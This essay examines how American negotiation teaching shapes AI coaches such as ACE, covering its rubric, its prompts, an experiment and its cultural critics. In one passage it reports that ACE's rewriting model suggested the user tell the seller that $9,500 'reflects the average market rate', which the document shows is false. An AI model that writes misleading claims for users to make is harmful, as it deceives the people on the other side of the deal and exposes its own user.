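# American Negotiation Teaching in AI Negotiators: How Culturally Specific Rules Become Machine Tactics

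## How negotiation is taught, and why the teaching is called American

A negotiation coach is an AI system that comments on a person's bargaining and suggests better moves. One such coach, ACE, comes from Columbia University. In a sample conversation in *ACE* (Shea, Kallala and colleagues, 2024), a user who wants to buy a used Honda asks an AI seller how much it wants for the car. The seller names $16,000, the user offers $12,500, and they agree on $13,500, which is all the money the user has. By ACE's rules, asking for the price was already an error, because a buyer should name the first price.

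Many shoppers would see nothing odd in asking. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that ACE follows an "American" style of negotiation, and that other cultures have different standards for what counts as a mistake. "American" here refers to the tactics that US business schools teach, not to what all Americans do. Even in the MBA class that supplied ACE's data, the buyer let the seller go first in 15 of 40 recorded negotiations. The AI seller in the example is a negotiating agent, an AI system that does the bargaining itself, either for a user or, as here, as a practice partner.

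### The basic terms, using one car

The Honda belongs to a classroom exercise in which each player gets a confidential sheet of instructions. Both sheets state that similar cars sell for $11,000 to $15,000. The buyer also learns that they have $13,500 and could spend it today on a Ford they like less. The seller also learns that a dealer will take the Honda in trade for $12,500.

The Ford and the dealer's offer are the players' alternatives to a deal. Teachers call a player's best alternative a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". It sets the player's walk-away price, the worst price they will accept. Here that is $13,500 for the buyer and $12,500 for the seller, so any price in between leaves both at least as well off as walking away. If the dealer had offered $14,000, no price would have suited both players, and ending in an impasse (no deal) would have been sensible.

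Within that $1,000 gap, the two are doing distributive bargaining, which means dividing one thing so that every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses. Each side therefore also sets a target price, the best price it realistically aims for. A buyer who knows the market range but not the dealer's offer might aim for $11,800, with no way of knowing that this price is out of reach.

Negotiators are advised to make their opening offer early because the first number named influences later judgments and offers, an effect called anchoring. A buyer who first hears $16,000 may come to feel that $13,500 is a good price, while a seller who first hears $10,500 may start to wonder whether asking for $12,500 is greedy.

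Integrative bargaining requires more than one issue and parties who value the issues differently. Suppose the seller also owns a bicycle rack that fits only this Honda. The seller could get $50 for it, while the buyer would otherwise pay $250 for one. If the rack goes with the car and the buyer adds $150 to the price, each side gains $100. Joint gains are the total value a deal creates for both sides. Counting only money, they come to $1,000 for the car alone, whatever the price, and $1,200 for the car with the rack.

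Researchers use the term "subjective value" for how satisfied negotiators are with the outcome, the process, the relationship and their own conduct. A buyer can get a good price and still be dissatisfied with all four.

### Where the rules come from

The most famous text in the field is *Getting to Yes*, which Roger Fisher and William Ury of the Harvard Negotiation Project published in 1981. They wanted to replace haggling, in which each side states a position and gives ground reluctantly, with what they called principled negotiation. It has four principles:

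- Separate the people from the problem. Negotiators should deal with anger, mistrust and misunderstanding directly, and should not try to buy goodwill with concessions on substance.
- Focus on interests, not positions. A position is what someone demands, and an interest is the reason for demanding it. The Honda buyer's position might be "$12,500", while the interest is a reliable car today with some money left over.
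- Invent options for mutual gain. The parties should think up many possible deals before judging any of them, which is how someone might come to mention the bicycle rack.
- Insist on using objective criteria. A published price for similar cars is a better basis for a deal than a contest of stubbornness.

Schoen (2021), in *Getting to Yes in the cross-cultural-context*, reports that *Getting to Yes* has sold more than 10 million copies, been translated into 30 languages and received 13,833 citations on Google Scholar. According to Abramson (2009), in *Outward Bound to Other Cultures*, the book's concepts are the foundation of most, if not all, negotiation and mediation training in the United States.

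ACE's price rules come from a different source, the business-school textbook *Essentials of Negotiation* by Roy Lewicki, David Saunders and Bruce Barry. Shea and colleagues rely on it for their account of single-item price bargaining and for the advice to state an opening price first and to give a reason with an offer. They cite *Getting to Yes* for a smaller point, that negotiators should avoid apologizing or using words that could sound like a personal attack. Much of the cultural criticism of American negotiation teaching is aimed at *Getting to Yes*, but Fisher and Ury were trying to get people to stop haggling, while ACE teaches buyers to haggle well by telling them to open first and low.

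Teachers nonetheless treat the two traditions as one body of knowledge. Avruch (2006), in *Toward an Expanded "Canon" of Negotiation Theory*, reproduces a list of six topics that Christopher Honeyman and Andrea Schneider identified as the accepted core of negotiation courses. The list includes distributive and integrative bargaining, walk-away prices and alternatives to a deal, brainstorming, preparation, communication skills, and personal style.

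Instructors usually teach all this through role-play. Students read their sheets and bargain, and then the instructor tells them what they did wrong. Shea and colleagues argue that lectures cannot teach bargaining, because it depends on reflexive habits, and that people do not pick up the tactics from experience alone either. They automate the instructor because small seminars are expensive. Unlike in real bargaining, every deal in a role-play can be scored, because whoever wrote the two sheets knows both walk-away prices.

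Enrollment in negotiation courses has risen substantially, but the effect of the teaching remains unclear, according to Perry's *Toward effective negotiation instruction at the graduate and professional level*. Perry also warns that enthusiastic students may leave overconfident and unprepared.

### The case that the canon carries cultural assumptions

Part of the complaint is about sampling. Brett and Crotty (2007), in *Culture and Negotiation*, write that much of what researchers know about negotiation comes from samples in the United States and northern Europe and reflects Western values and assumptions. Their chapter reviews experiments by Brett and others, a couple of which show that even basic terms mean different things in different places.

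In American teaching, a good alternative to a deal gives a negotiator power, so a buyer with a Ford in reserve can be tough. Brett and Okumura tested this in 1998 with 47 American pairs, 18 Japanese pairs and 30 mixed pairs. The Japanese negotiators did not value alternatives as a source of power the way the Americans did. Negotiators in mixed pairs understood each other's priorities less well than those in same-culture pairs, and were less able to turn what they learned into joint gains.

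Another example is joint gains, which researchers often use to measure how good a negotiation was. When Tinsley and Pillutla told negotiators to cooperate, the Americans took this to mean that they should make the total as large as possible, while the Hong Kong Chinese thought they should divide things equally. An instructor who grades on joint gains would mark the Hong Kong students down for missing a goal they were not pursuing.

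These experiments provide observed behavior, which most of the debate lacks, but they are small. Another comparison in the chapter, between Norwegians and Mexicans, had 12 pairs from each country and six mixed pairs.

Kevin Avruch, an anthropologist at George Mason University, objects to the assumptions behind negotiation teaching, which go deeper than the choice of samples. In *Culture and negotiation pedagogy*, Avruch (2000) complains that most writing on negotiation either misrepresents culture or all but ignores it, and sets out six related ideas about what culture is not before turning to how a class might teach it. In the later essay, he traces the whole canon back to rational choice theory, the part of economics that treats people as maximizing whatever they value, and to one model situation, a buyer meeting a seller. The vocabulary reflects these origins, since negotiators "create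 value", "claim value" and try not to "leave money on the table". The model works less well when people from different cultures value different kinds of things, because those things may not be interchangeable, and the model needs them to be.

Both of Avruch's pieces are conceptual arguments without new data, and the 2006 essay is mainly about conflicts over identity, ideology and values. Bargaining over a used car is very close to the model situation. Avruch also concedes that rational choice may still be useful as advice on how to get the most out of a deal, even where it fails to describe what people do. ACE is a coach and gives advice, so a defender of it could accept nearly everything in the essay.

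Abramson, an American law professor, has taught these courses at home for two decades, taught them in eight other countries, and spent two days watching a training program in Rome. This personal experience is thin evidence for a general claim, but the failures Abramson describes are specific enough to be useful.

- Asking "why?" is the standard American way to uncover someone's interests. Dutch lawyers politely informed Abramson that their mediators learn not to ask it, because the question carries a touch of criticism. They ask "what is the reason?" instead.
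- A colleague, John Barkai, adapted a well-known exercise about two people who want the same orange. For a class in Micronesia he made it a coconut, with one side needing the milk and the other the meat. He later learned that the same coconut can rarely serve both needs.
- When haggling for purchases in China, Abramson got worse prices than the students on the trip. Opening offers were more padded than he was used to, and people took more pleasure in the back-and-forth.

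The Dutch case is the hardest to fit into a simple division between West and East, because the Netherlands is clearly Western.

The most systematic attempt to settle the matter is Schoen's. A search for quantitative studies of culture and negotiation turned up 552 publications, and the review ended with 97 findings from 49 of them, dated 1992 to 2016. Schoen matched each finding to a piece of advice in *Getting to Yes*, or to the negotiating attitudes, communication and outcomes around it, and recorded which kind of culture it concerned. The main measure was individualism, a national score from the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede's surveys of IBM managers. The United States scores high and China scores low. For the four principles the counts look like this, with "other" standing for findings about cultural traits besides individualism:

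| Principle | Findings | Success likelier | Success less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the people from the problem | 16 | 4 individualist, 1 collectivist, 1 other | 2 individualist, 8 collectivist |
| Focus on interests, not positions | 2 | 1 individualist | 1 collectivist |
| Invent options for mutual gain | 25 | 4 individualist, 7 collectivist, 3 other | 6 individualist, 1 collectivist, 4 other |
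| Insist on using objective criteria | 5 | 1 individualist | 2 individualist, 2 collectivist |

Schoen concludes that research does not support the universality of the method, and that practitioners outside the West should use it with caution, if at all. The first conclusion seems right, but the table does not justify so strong a warning. Only one principle clearly leans Western. Inventing options leans the other way, and the other two principles have only seven findings between them. In the studies that measured results, six of the eight findings of higher joint gains came from collectivist cultures, which would be surprising if the method for producing joint gains suited individualists best.

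There are also problems with the way the review counts:

- It admits only statistically significant findings that support a hypothesis. A study that expected a cultural difference and found none would generally have no way in, so the method is good at finding differences and bad at finding sameness.
- Most of the findings do not test anyone using the book's advice. For instance, a finding that people in individualist countries are more comfortable negotiating with strangers counts as a sign that the first principle will work better there. That is an inference, and a fairly long one.
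- Schoen has a commercial interest in the answer. Schoen Negotiation's *Harvard Method in Cross-Cultural Negotiations* advertises cross-cultural training that draws directly on the review.

The review contains little about the Honda buyer's mistake. In *Lacking pluralism?*, an earlier survey of the same literature, Schoen remarks that cross-cultural researchers had studied first offers only sporadically, even though the first offer may be among the most important influences on the outcome.

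### The defenders' reply

Fisher and Ury did not mention culture in 1981. The submitted draft of Schoen's (2021) review, *'Getting to yes' in the cross-cultural-context*, quotes the advice they eventually added with their later co-author Bruce Patton, which was to look for differences in behavior and custom but not to stereotype individuals. In a 2013 preface they wrote that every foreign edition sold had convinced them their suggestions carried over to very different cultures. Sales are poor evidence for this because people often buy advice that does not work.

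Abramson makes a much better defense, even though many of the failures above are Abramson's own. Critics had argued that "interests" is a Western idea about autonomous individuals, at odds with, for example, Islamic values of interdependence and community. Abramson answers that they have read the book too narrowly. Fisher and Ury count security, belonging and recognition among the most powerful interests, and they allow that a relationship can matter more than the substance of a deal. On this reading, the concept of an interest is culturally neutral, though people's interests vary by culture. A trainer in any country can ask what each side cares about, so long as the participants supply the answers. Abramson cites Wallace Warfield's success in teaching interest-based negotiation in Rwanda, but also another scholar's worry that the local context kept Aboriginal people in Australia from voicing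 their interests in a mediation session.

The institutions behind the canon have moved in this direction too. *Rethinking Negotiation Teaching* (Honeyman, Coben and De Palo, 2009) collects proposals for redesigning courses for global audiences. Harvard's Program on Negotiation now offers guidance such as *Overcoming Cultural Barriers in Negotiation*, which includes advice to consider culture before apologizing.

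Abramson's defense works, but it leaves the principle too general to help the Honda buyer decide what to do next. If an interest is anything a person cares about, then everyone everywhere has interests. Avruch describes the same move in economics, where anyone who defines utility as whatever people value will find people maximizing it everywhere.

The reply also works much better for some parts of the canon than for others. "Find out what the other side needs" can be adapted to local circumstances, but "Name your price before the seller does" leaves hardly any room for adaptation, since a buyer either did so or did not. A rule that specific might still be good advice in Shanghai or São Paulo, but the flexibility of *Getting to Yes* doesn't show that it is. That would take separate evidence that the rule gets people better deals in the places where they use it.

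### Dignity, face and honor, and the trouble with national averages

Researchers group cultures to work out where a given rule should hold. Besides individualism, a common basis for grouping is the source of a person's sense of worth. In dignity cultures, worth comes from within, and other people cannot easily take it away. In face cultures, it depends on the regard of others within a hierarchy. In honor cultures, it rests on a reputation that the person must be ready to defend. Researchers usually treat the United States as a dignity culture and China as a face culture, and look for honor cultures in the Middle East, among other places.

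In *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and Ury define saving face as a person's need to reconcile his stand in a negotiation with his principles and past words. This is very nearly a dignity account of face, because it leaves out how other people see him. Abramson reports that students and lawyers from Asian backgrounds are surprised whenever they hear this definition, because their idea of face is much broader. Abramson also quotes two specialists on Chinese business, John Graham and Mark Lam, who say that face defines a person's place in a social network. They warn that anger or aggression makes both sides lose face, and that the mock tantrums some Western negotiators use as a tactic invariably backfire in China. The typology therefore gives a reason to expect trouble from particular tactics, which an individualism score alone does not.

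Its main weakness, shared by nearly all work in this field, is that researchers assign the labels to whole countries, and a national average hides the variation among the people who live there. Brett and Crotty defend the practice by arguing that national borders mark off political, economic and social institutions, which both carry and reflect a culture's values. But they acknowledge that the measured cultural values of individual negotiators do not predict behavior very well. They conclude that culture describes the central tendency of a group and that using it to predict a single person is a mistake. Avruch reaches the same conclusion from anthropology. He argues that members of a group never hold its values evenly, so "Christian charity" can be a cliché to one person while another organizes a whole life around it.

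One of Abramson's stories shows how quickly a national label can fail. In 2004 an American organization ran its first mediation training in Beijing, and several participants asked the trainer to drop the role-plays. Some of the most senior people were uncomfortable performing in front of colleagues and juniors. The trainer came back the next year with younger participants, many of whom had studied in the West, and they had no objection. The first group's discomfort was therefore not enough to conclude that role-play does not suit a face culture.

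The averages themselves often rest on weak evidence. Tufts Magazine's *A World of Difference* describes ten ways in which negotiating style varies across cultures, based on a survey in which 310 negotiators of twelve nationalities, about 26 people per nationality, rated themselves. Schoen found that 82 of 113 findings in the academic literature relied on the individualism score alone, and that they contradicted one another on basic matters. High and low scores were each associated with both competitive and cooperative strategies.

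So a coach that swapped its American rules for Chinese ones when it learned its user was Chinese could easily make new mistakes. Michael Morris, one of the researchers who built ACE, has studied this problem. Columbia Business School's *When Culture Counts*, which describes that work, says that comparisons of large samples of managers support the national patterns, but that managers are often wrong to expect the person across the table to follow them. Morris and colleagues gave people negotiation problems under varying conditions to find out when a cultural norm affects behavior, which is more useful to know about a counterpart than nationality.

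## How a classroom rubric becomes an automated coach

ACE doesn't adjust for culture. It applies one rubric (a written list of rules for marking a negotiator's moves right or wrong) to every user, whoever they expect to face. Shea and colleagues published its prompts, error counts and test results in October 2024, so a reader can trace a piece of classroom advice from the textbook to the correction a user sees. The system runs on two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Current models would probably run it better, but the rubric would be the same.

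### Forty conversations about cars

The data came from a negotiation course for MBA students. Fifty students each bargained three times, with a different counterpart and a different kind of car each time, and recorded the audio. Of the 75 possible recordings, Shea and colleagues collected 42 and could use 40, of which 30 ended in a deal.

They drew up eight categories of error from these transcripts, the Lewicki textbook and advice from negotiation instructors. Each is a True or False question about the buyer, and False means the buyer made a mistake. Two categories cover the buyer's preparation and six cover the conversation. The last column below shows how well ACE detected each mistake, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two preparation categories have no score because ACE checks them by simple arithmetic.

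| Category | What the buyer should do | Students' errors | Detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic walk-away point | Set a maximum price that fits the facts on the sheet | 7 of 40 | – |
| Strategic target price | Aim for a price that is ambitious but realistic | 15 of 40 | – |
| Breaking the ice | Start with social conversation | 28 of 40 | 0.83 |
| Giving the first offer | Name a price before the seller does | 15 of 40 | 0.93 |
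| Ambitious opening point | Open low enough to leave room to reach the target | 18 of 40 | 0.85 |
| Strong counteroffer | Avoid conceding too much at once | 34 of 73 | 0.73 |
| Including rationale | Give a reason with each early offer | 25 of 112 | 0.67 |
| Strategic closing | End so that the seller feels successful and committed | 36 of 40 | 0.54 |

The counts for counteroffers and rationales are per offer, and the others are per conversation.

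### Where a convention turns into a mistake

Some of these rules depend on culture much more than others. The walk-away rule depends on it hardly at all, because a buyer who has $13,500 should not plan to pay $14,000 in any country. Whether to chat before discussing money and whether to compliment the seller's toughness at the end are largely matters of custom. Naming the first price is somewhere in between, because the advice rests on research about anchoring but also on an assumption about how the seller will take it. The rubric puts all eight rules in the same form, so skipping the small talk and planning to overspend are both simply marked False.

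The format also discards the buyer's reasons. One buyer might ask the seller's price out of nervousness, and another because naming a figure first would seem pushy where he grew up. Both get a False. A seminar instructor could ask them why, but ACE has no step for that.

To check the labels, two of the paper's authors marked the same 288 turns of dialogue and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement, so 0.87 is a good score. It shows that the definitions are clear enough for two people on the project to apply them in the same way, but not that the rules are right, in the United States or anywhere else. A test of the rules would compare the prices students got when they followed each one with the prices they got when they broke it. The paper's analysis of the transcripts only counts errors.

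The transcripts came from students on a negotiation course, which Shea and colleagues present as an advantage over earlier datasets that relied on online workers. By the rubric's standards, the students still made errors in closing in 36 of 40 conversations and in icebreaking in 28. (The paper does not break the class down by nationality, so some of them may not have been American.) High error rates are a good reason to teach these skills, since a course should teach things people don't already do. But they also mean that the rubric records what instructors recommend, not how people in the United States buy cars.

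The closing figure is also problematic because only 30 of the conversations ended in a deal. At least six of the 36 closing errors must therefore come from conversations with no deal to close.

### From a message to a correction

ACE turns the rubric into coaching in seven steps:

1. The user reads the buyer's sheet and enters a walk-away price, a target price and a planned opening offer, along with a reason for it and some questions to ask.
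2. GPT-4 plays the seller, and the two bargain by text until they agree.
3. GPT-4 goes through the user's messages and extracts any price. Its prompt includes nine handwritten examples, such as one that turns "10k to 11k" into a range of 10000 to 11000.
4. The system applies the rubric's formulas to the extracted prices. These settle whether the opening was low enough and whether the later concessions were too large.
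5. GPT-4o gives a True or False verdict on the categories that depend on wording. It works from the definition of the error and, for harder categories, from labeled examples out of the student transcripts.
6. For each mistake, GPT-4o writes a comment modeled on one or two that instructors wrote by hand.
7. GPT-4o rewrites the user's message so that it satisfies all the comments.

In the sample Honda conversation, the seller asked for $16,000 and the user answered, "That seems high, could you do $12,500?" ACE found three mistakes in this line. The user had let the seller name the first price, had opened too high and had given no proper reason. ACE's comment begins, "Negotiation research finds a benefit to speaking your opening offer first." Neither this comment nor any other in the paper's worked example mentions where the research took place or whom it studied. Shea and colleagues tell their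 readers that the style is American, but a user reading these comments would not learn that.

ACE then suggested a better message, which offers $9,500 and adds that this price "reflects the average market rate". The buyer's sheet puts similar cars at $11,000 to $15,000, so the coach has written a false statement for the user to make to the seller. The prompts show how this happened. At the rewriting step, GPT-4o receives the user's message and the comments but not the sheet, and is instructed to match every comment and to add a few reasons where they are missing. The instructions also attribute the comments to "different teachers", although GPT-4o wrote them. The process has no step for a model or the user to flag a rule that does not suit the situation.

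The rubric shapes the opponent as well as the marking. GPT-4, which plays the seller, gave away too much when it had the seller's full sheet, so it gets a summary. It also tended to drop to its lowest acceptable price too quickly, so the researchers give it a false limit, higher than the real one, and lower it as the conversation goes on. After the first turn, they set this limit at a price that would count as a strong counteroffer under their scheme. The seller also has a scripted refusal for any offer below $8,000. Users therefore practice against a seller that uses much the same tactics they are learning. They can reasonably drill a technique this way, but they won't learn much about how someone who learned to bargain differently would respond to it.

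For the last set of comments, GPT-4o reads the whole conversation and follows a short list of instructions, rather than the eight categories, to comment on the user's politeness, firmness and choice of words.

### How well ACE detects mistakes

Shea and colleagues compared ACE's labels with human labels on 26 conversations (494 turns) that they had not used to develop the system. ACE agreed with the humans at least 90% of the time in every category. That figure overstates how well ACE detects mistakes, because most turns contain no mistake of any given kind, so a program that never flagged one would also be right most of the time.

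F1 is a stricter measure that combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that the system finds). In the paper's table, F1 ranges from 0.93 for giving the first offer to 0.54 for closing, though the text gives the top score as 0.97.

The scores appear to be averages over the two possible answers, True and False, so a program that always gave the same answer would get close to 0.5. In the paper's test on counteroffers, for example, the older model GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 91% but a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.48, which is what a program would get if it never changed its answer. ACE's 0.54 on closing is only slightly better, and closing is both the rule students broke most often and the one ACE is worst at enforcing.

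GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4o on prices but better on icebreaking (0.95 against 0.83) and on closing (0.66 against 0.54). With so few conversations, a handful of disputed cases could explain both gaps. Still, it would be odd for a weaker model to do better on the two most social rules if they had clear right answers.

### The experiment

The main evidence for ACE is a randomized experiment with 374 native English speakers in the United States. Shea and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone played the buyer against the GPT-4 seller twice, first for the Honda and then for a summer sublet. Between the two negotiations, one group got ACE's feedback, another got suggestions from GPT-4 without the rubric, and a third got no feedback. A smaller study had found that the two scenarios were about equally difficult.

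| Condition | People | Average price, Honda | Average price, sublet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE feedback | 119 | $12,891 | $7,528 |
| GPT-4 suggestions | 129 | $12,889 | $7,751 |
| No feedback | 126 | $12,948 | $7,827 |

The groups started out level, but the ACE group then paid about $300 less for the sublet than the group without feedback. The buyer could pay up to $8,100 and the seller's minimum was $7,500, so $300 is half the bargaining range. This is a large effect for one short session, and it carried over from cars to apartments. In an earlier pilot, where 96 people bargained over the Honda twice, only ACE users improved. ACE users in the main experiment also spent longer on the second negotiation, averaging about 504 seconds, compared with 363 for the group without feedback.

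They rated their progress only slightly higher than the others did, at 4.34 out of 5 against 4.19 and 4.17. The paper calls this difference significant, but the p-value is 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The results for the group given plain GPT-4 suggestions show that not all AI advice helps human negotiators. The method came from earlier work on training AI negotiators. In simulations, an AI buyer paid $12,788 on average with the suggestions and $12,984 without them. Human buyers got no measurable benefit from them. Shea and colleagues conclude that language models may be poor stand-ins for human learners, which is also a reason not to test a coach's cultural fit on simulated negotiators from other countries.

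The experiment supports the rubric as a package. Users received feedback on all the categories at once, so the whole gain could have come from opening lower and conceding more slowly, with the small talk and the modest closing contributing nothing. No group read the eight rules without the AI, so it also isn't clear how much the AI added.

It matters that the counterpart was a bot, because a bot doesn't take offense or tell others about a rude buyer. Shea and colleagues list as a limitation that language models tend to be agreeable and are not hardball bargainers. The sublet prices suggest that the bot may also not have followed its instructions. The ACE group's average price was only $28 above the seller's minimum, yet the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was $659. Both numbers can be right only if some prices were below the $7,500 minimum. Either the bot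 sometimes sold below its minimum, or some of the recorded prices are wrong. If it did sell below its minimum, part of ACE's advantage may have come from pushing a bot past the point where a human would have walked away.

Finally, the experiment measured success by how low the price was, though participants also had other goals. Before they started, they rated the importance of several goals on a five-point scale. A favorable deal averaged about 4.5, a fair deal 4.3 to 4.5, and an agreeable process 4.1 to 4.2, while being a tough bargainer came last at about 3.4. There was no human seller who could report on the goals other than a favorable deal.

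Some evidence suggests that the way people negotiate can be related to their satisfaction without predicting how good a deal they get. In *Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change*, Urmi (2026) had 50 pairs of people negotiate salary, bonus, stock options and vacation days for a job offer over six rounds of chat. After the third round, one person in each pair learned that their alternative to a deal had improved. The conversations then became more positional, and the people whose behavior shifted most in that direction reported less rapport and lower subjective value, even after accounting for the deal they got. Their change in behavior did not reliably predict a better or worse deal. Every pair got the same interruption, so the shift may partly reflect an approaching deadline, and the link with satisfaction is only a correlation. Urmi argues that designers of AI coaches should track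 outcomes and experience separately. ACE's experiment tracked only the buyer's outcome.

Shea and colleagues briefly acknowledge at the end of the paper that ACE "may not be as useful" to people who want to negotiate in other cultural contexts. The admission is candid but mild, because a coach could make its users worse negotiators if it teaches a rule that gives offense in another culture, rather than one that is merely unnecessary there. The experiment could not distinguish between these outcomes because all the buyers were US-based and the seller was software.

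### Newer coaches and the people who tested them

Coaching is now one of the standard roles for AI in negotiation. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* (September 2026) lists it alongside bargaining on someone's behalf, supporting a team and mediating. According to Kellogg School of Management (2026), MBA students at Northwestern University build AI negotiation coaches and agents as coursework, and the course materials suggest that a good coach needs warmth and empathy as well as a grasp of economics. The newer systems with published trials have moved away from haggling over prices, but the trial participants are still American.

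Trucey is an AI coach that prepares employees to ask their boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, based it mainly on a framework by Leigh Thompson and Jeanne Brett, who also compared American and Japanese negotiators. The user describes the boss's personality, and Trucey gives advice and then plays the boss. It draws on examples that range from ultimatums to collaborative problem-solving, rather than marking moves True or False. It adapts to the boss's personality and the working relationship, but its design includes no step for adapting to culture.

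The researchers required all 267 participants to have experience of a US workplace because they reasoned that cultural norms strongly shape negotiation strategies. This is sound experimental practice, but it means that the trial provides little evidence about people without that experience.

Participants used Trucey, ordinary ChatGPT or a plain text handbook with the same negotiation content as Trucey. Trucey users' fear of negotiating fell by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, while ChatGPT users' rose by 0.14. Psychological empowerment, which includes feeling competent and having an impact, rose by 0.26 among handbook users and by 0.04 in each AI group. Participants also found the handbook easier to use than Trucey. The study didn't include a real negotiation, so it is not known which group would have got more raises.

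*AI-Mediated Negotiation* (Duddu, Parekh and colleagues, 2026), a later reflection on the project, attributes the handbook's success to control. According to the paper, people preparing for a difficult conversation want to see all the material, skip around and go back, but a chatbot gives them advice one piece at a time. This explanation is plausible, though it comes from interviews with 15 people, mostly early in technology careers, and the researchers did not measure mental effort directly. The paper concludes that the assumptions a coach makes about how people prepare are not neutral, and the same is true of assumptions about how people bargain. The handbook's success also makes it seem more important that ACE's experiment had no group given a printed list of ACE's eight rules, since that group might have done surprisingly well.

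Duddu and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's advice contained several elements of the Brett and Thompson framework, though no one had asked for them. They measured this by how closely the wording of the advice resembled examples of each element. This is weak evidence that the model has learned that particular theory, since almost any advice about asking for a raise will mention interests and power. But it does suggest that a coach given no explicit rubric would still follow an implicit one.

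Even within this American sample, no single style of coaching suited everyone. *Not My Truce* (Duddu, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) sorted the same 267 people into three personality profiles. Outgoing, emotionally stable people gained most from the handbook. More reserved people gained more confidence from Trucey than from ChatGPT, and anxious, less conscientious people gained little from any of the three. The ChatGPT and handbook groups had fewer than 70 people each, which leaves only about 22 per profile in each group, so these patterns need to be replicated before anyone designs a coach around them. If they hold up, a coach that adapted only to nationality would miss much of what makes people respond differently.

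NegotiAge contrasts most sharply with ACE. It teaches family members of people with dementia to handle disputes with the patient, with relatives and with doctors. Ramirez‐Zohfeld, Murawski and colleagues (2026, *NegotiAge*), a team that includes Brett, based it on a framework that distinguishes interests, rights and power. Users watch short videos and then negotiate with animated characters. The system selects the characters' replies from more than 1,000 lines supplied by a panel of caregivers, clinicians and older adults. In one exercise, a parent refuses help with the housework, and treating the parent as ACE's buyer treats the seller would defeat the purpose of the exercise.

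Of the 132 caregivers who started, across 23 US states, 125 completed the survey a month later. Their scores on a standard measure of caregiver burden had fallen by 3.24 points from an average of about 38. Everyone did at least one exercise, so there was no untreated group, and some of the fall might have happened anyway. Better evidence is that caregivers randomly assigned to two or more exercises saw a significantly larger reduction than those assigned to one. Among caregivers who used the training in real life, "forcing", or pushing one's own position through, also declined, and the researchers count this as an improvement. ACE and NegotiAge both come from American universities and were both tested on people in the United States, yet ACE rewards users for pressing harder and NegotiAge rewards them for pressing less. Even within one country, what counts as a mistake depends on the relationship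 and the stakes.

ACE's prompt contains a fixed preference for firmness. At a March 2025 summit where Morris presented ACE, Harang Ju of MIT described an experiment that instead varies the style of the messages an AI suggests during a live negotiation. According to the Program on Negotiation's *PON AI Summit*, some participants get suggestions built around warmth and others around dominance, and the hypothesis is that each style helps the people who are receptive to it. The summary gives no results.

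The coach with the most international users has the least published evidence. The Thunderbird School of Global Management in Arizona launched its Digital Negotiation Assistant in 2025 for classes that include students from every continent. ASU News' *AI is transforming negotiation training for the next global leaders* (2025) describes spoken practice in several languages, followed by a scorecard for clear communication, problem-solving, framing questions and finding common ground. Students can also see where they "failed to hold firm on pricing". Denis Leclerc, the professor behind it, argues that a bot removes the "noise" of accents and cultural misunderstanding because it measures only words and strategy. This may well be fairer to students with strong accents, but much of the cultural difference in bargaining lies in words and strategy. ASU News doesn't mention any change to the scorecard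 when a student switches language.

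## Opening offers: when an ordinary first price is marked as a mistake

Under ACE's rules, buyers who ask a seller "How much do you want for it?" have already made one mistake, and the arithmetic in the rules makes it hard to avoid a second in their reply. Five of the eight rules concern prices, and Shea and colleagues define these exactly enough for anyone to work out which opening offers pass.

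The formulas use the buyer's walk-away price (W), the buyer's target price (T), the seller's current price (S) and the buyer's opening offer (O):

- W must equal the budget, if the buyer's sheet states one.
- T must lie in the lowest third of the range between the bottom of the market and W.
- The buyer should name a price before the seller does.
- If the buyer goes first, O can be at most 0.9 × T. If the seller has already asked for S, the midpoint of the two openings, (S + O) / 2, can be at most T.
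- Each of the buyer's next three offers must stay below the midpoint between the buyer's previous offer and either S or W, whichever is lower.

The midpoint formula makes sense if both sides concede at about the same pace, because they will then meet halfway between their opening offers. In that case, a buyer who wants to settle at T should open as far below T as the seller opened above it.

### What the Honda buyer may offer

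ACE's sample comments include the highest acceptable target for the Honda, $11,833. Most of the other limits given here come from putting figures from the Honda buyer's sheet into the formulas, and do not appear in the paper by Shea and colleagues.

Similar cars start at $11,000, and the buyer's walk-away price is $13,500. The target must fall in the lowest third of that range, between $11,000 and $11,833. A buyer who goes first can then open at no more than $10,650 with the highest permitted target, or $9,900 with the lowest. Every buyer who goes first under these rules therefore has to open below the price of the cheapest similar car.

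Suppose the seller speaks first and asks for $16,000, as in ACE's sample conversation. The highest reply that passes is 2T − S, or $7,666 with the highest permitted target and $6,000 with the lowest. But the seller bot is prompted to dismiss any offer under $8,000 as very unrealistic and to request one "that aligns with the market range", so no reply to $16,000 can satisfy both the coach and the seller. The conflict arises when the seller asks for more than about $15,667 with the highest target, or more than $14,000, an ordinary asking price for this car, with the lowest.

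ACE's sample feedback hides the problem because ACE does not use the same target throughout. It marked the user's target of $13,000 as too high, but still used that figure to judge the user's reply to the $16,000 ask, and so recommended an opening below $10,000. The $9,500 it then suggested would fail the same test with any target that ACE approves. In the preparation comments, ACE had told the user that their target was $11,700, a figure the user never gave.

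ACE's warning about offense is also in tension with its formulas. Its model comment for a buyer whose target is below the market range says that such a target "may cause offense". But the seller hears the opening offer, not the target, and the formulas require that offer to be below the market range.

### Four buyers and their marks

The table compares a buyer who follows the rubric with three who don't. All four have a target of $11,833 and a walk-away price of $13,500, and the seller asks for $16,000 if the buyer waits.

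| Buyer | Opening offer | Named a price first | Opened low enough | Seller bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rubric | $10,500 | True | True | Keeps talking |
| Opens near the price they expect to pay | $12,900 | True | False | Keeps talking |
| Waits for the seller, then replies moderately | $12,500 | False | False | Keeps talking |
| Waits for the seller, then offers half | $8,000 | False | False | Keeps talking, but would refuse $7,999 |

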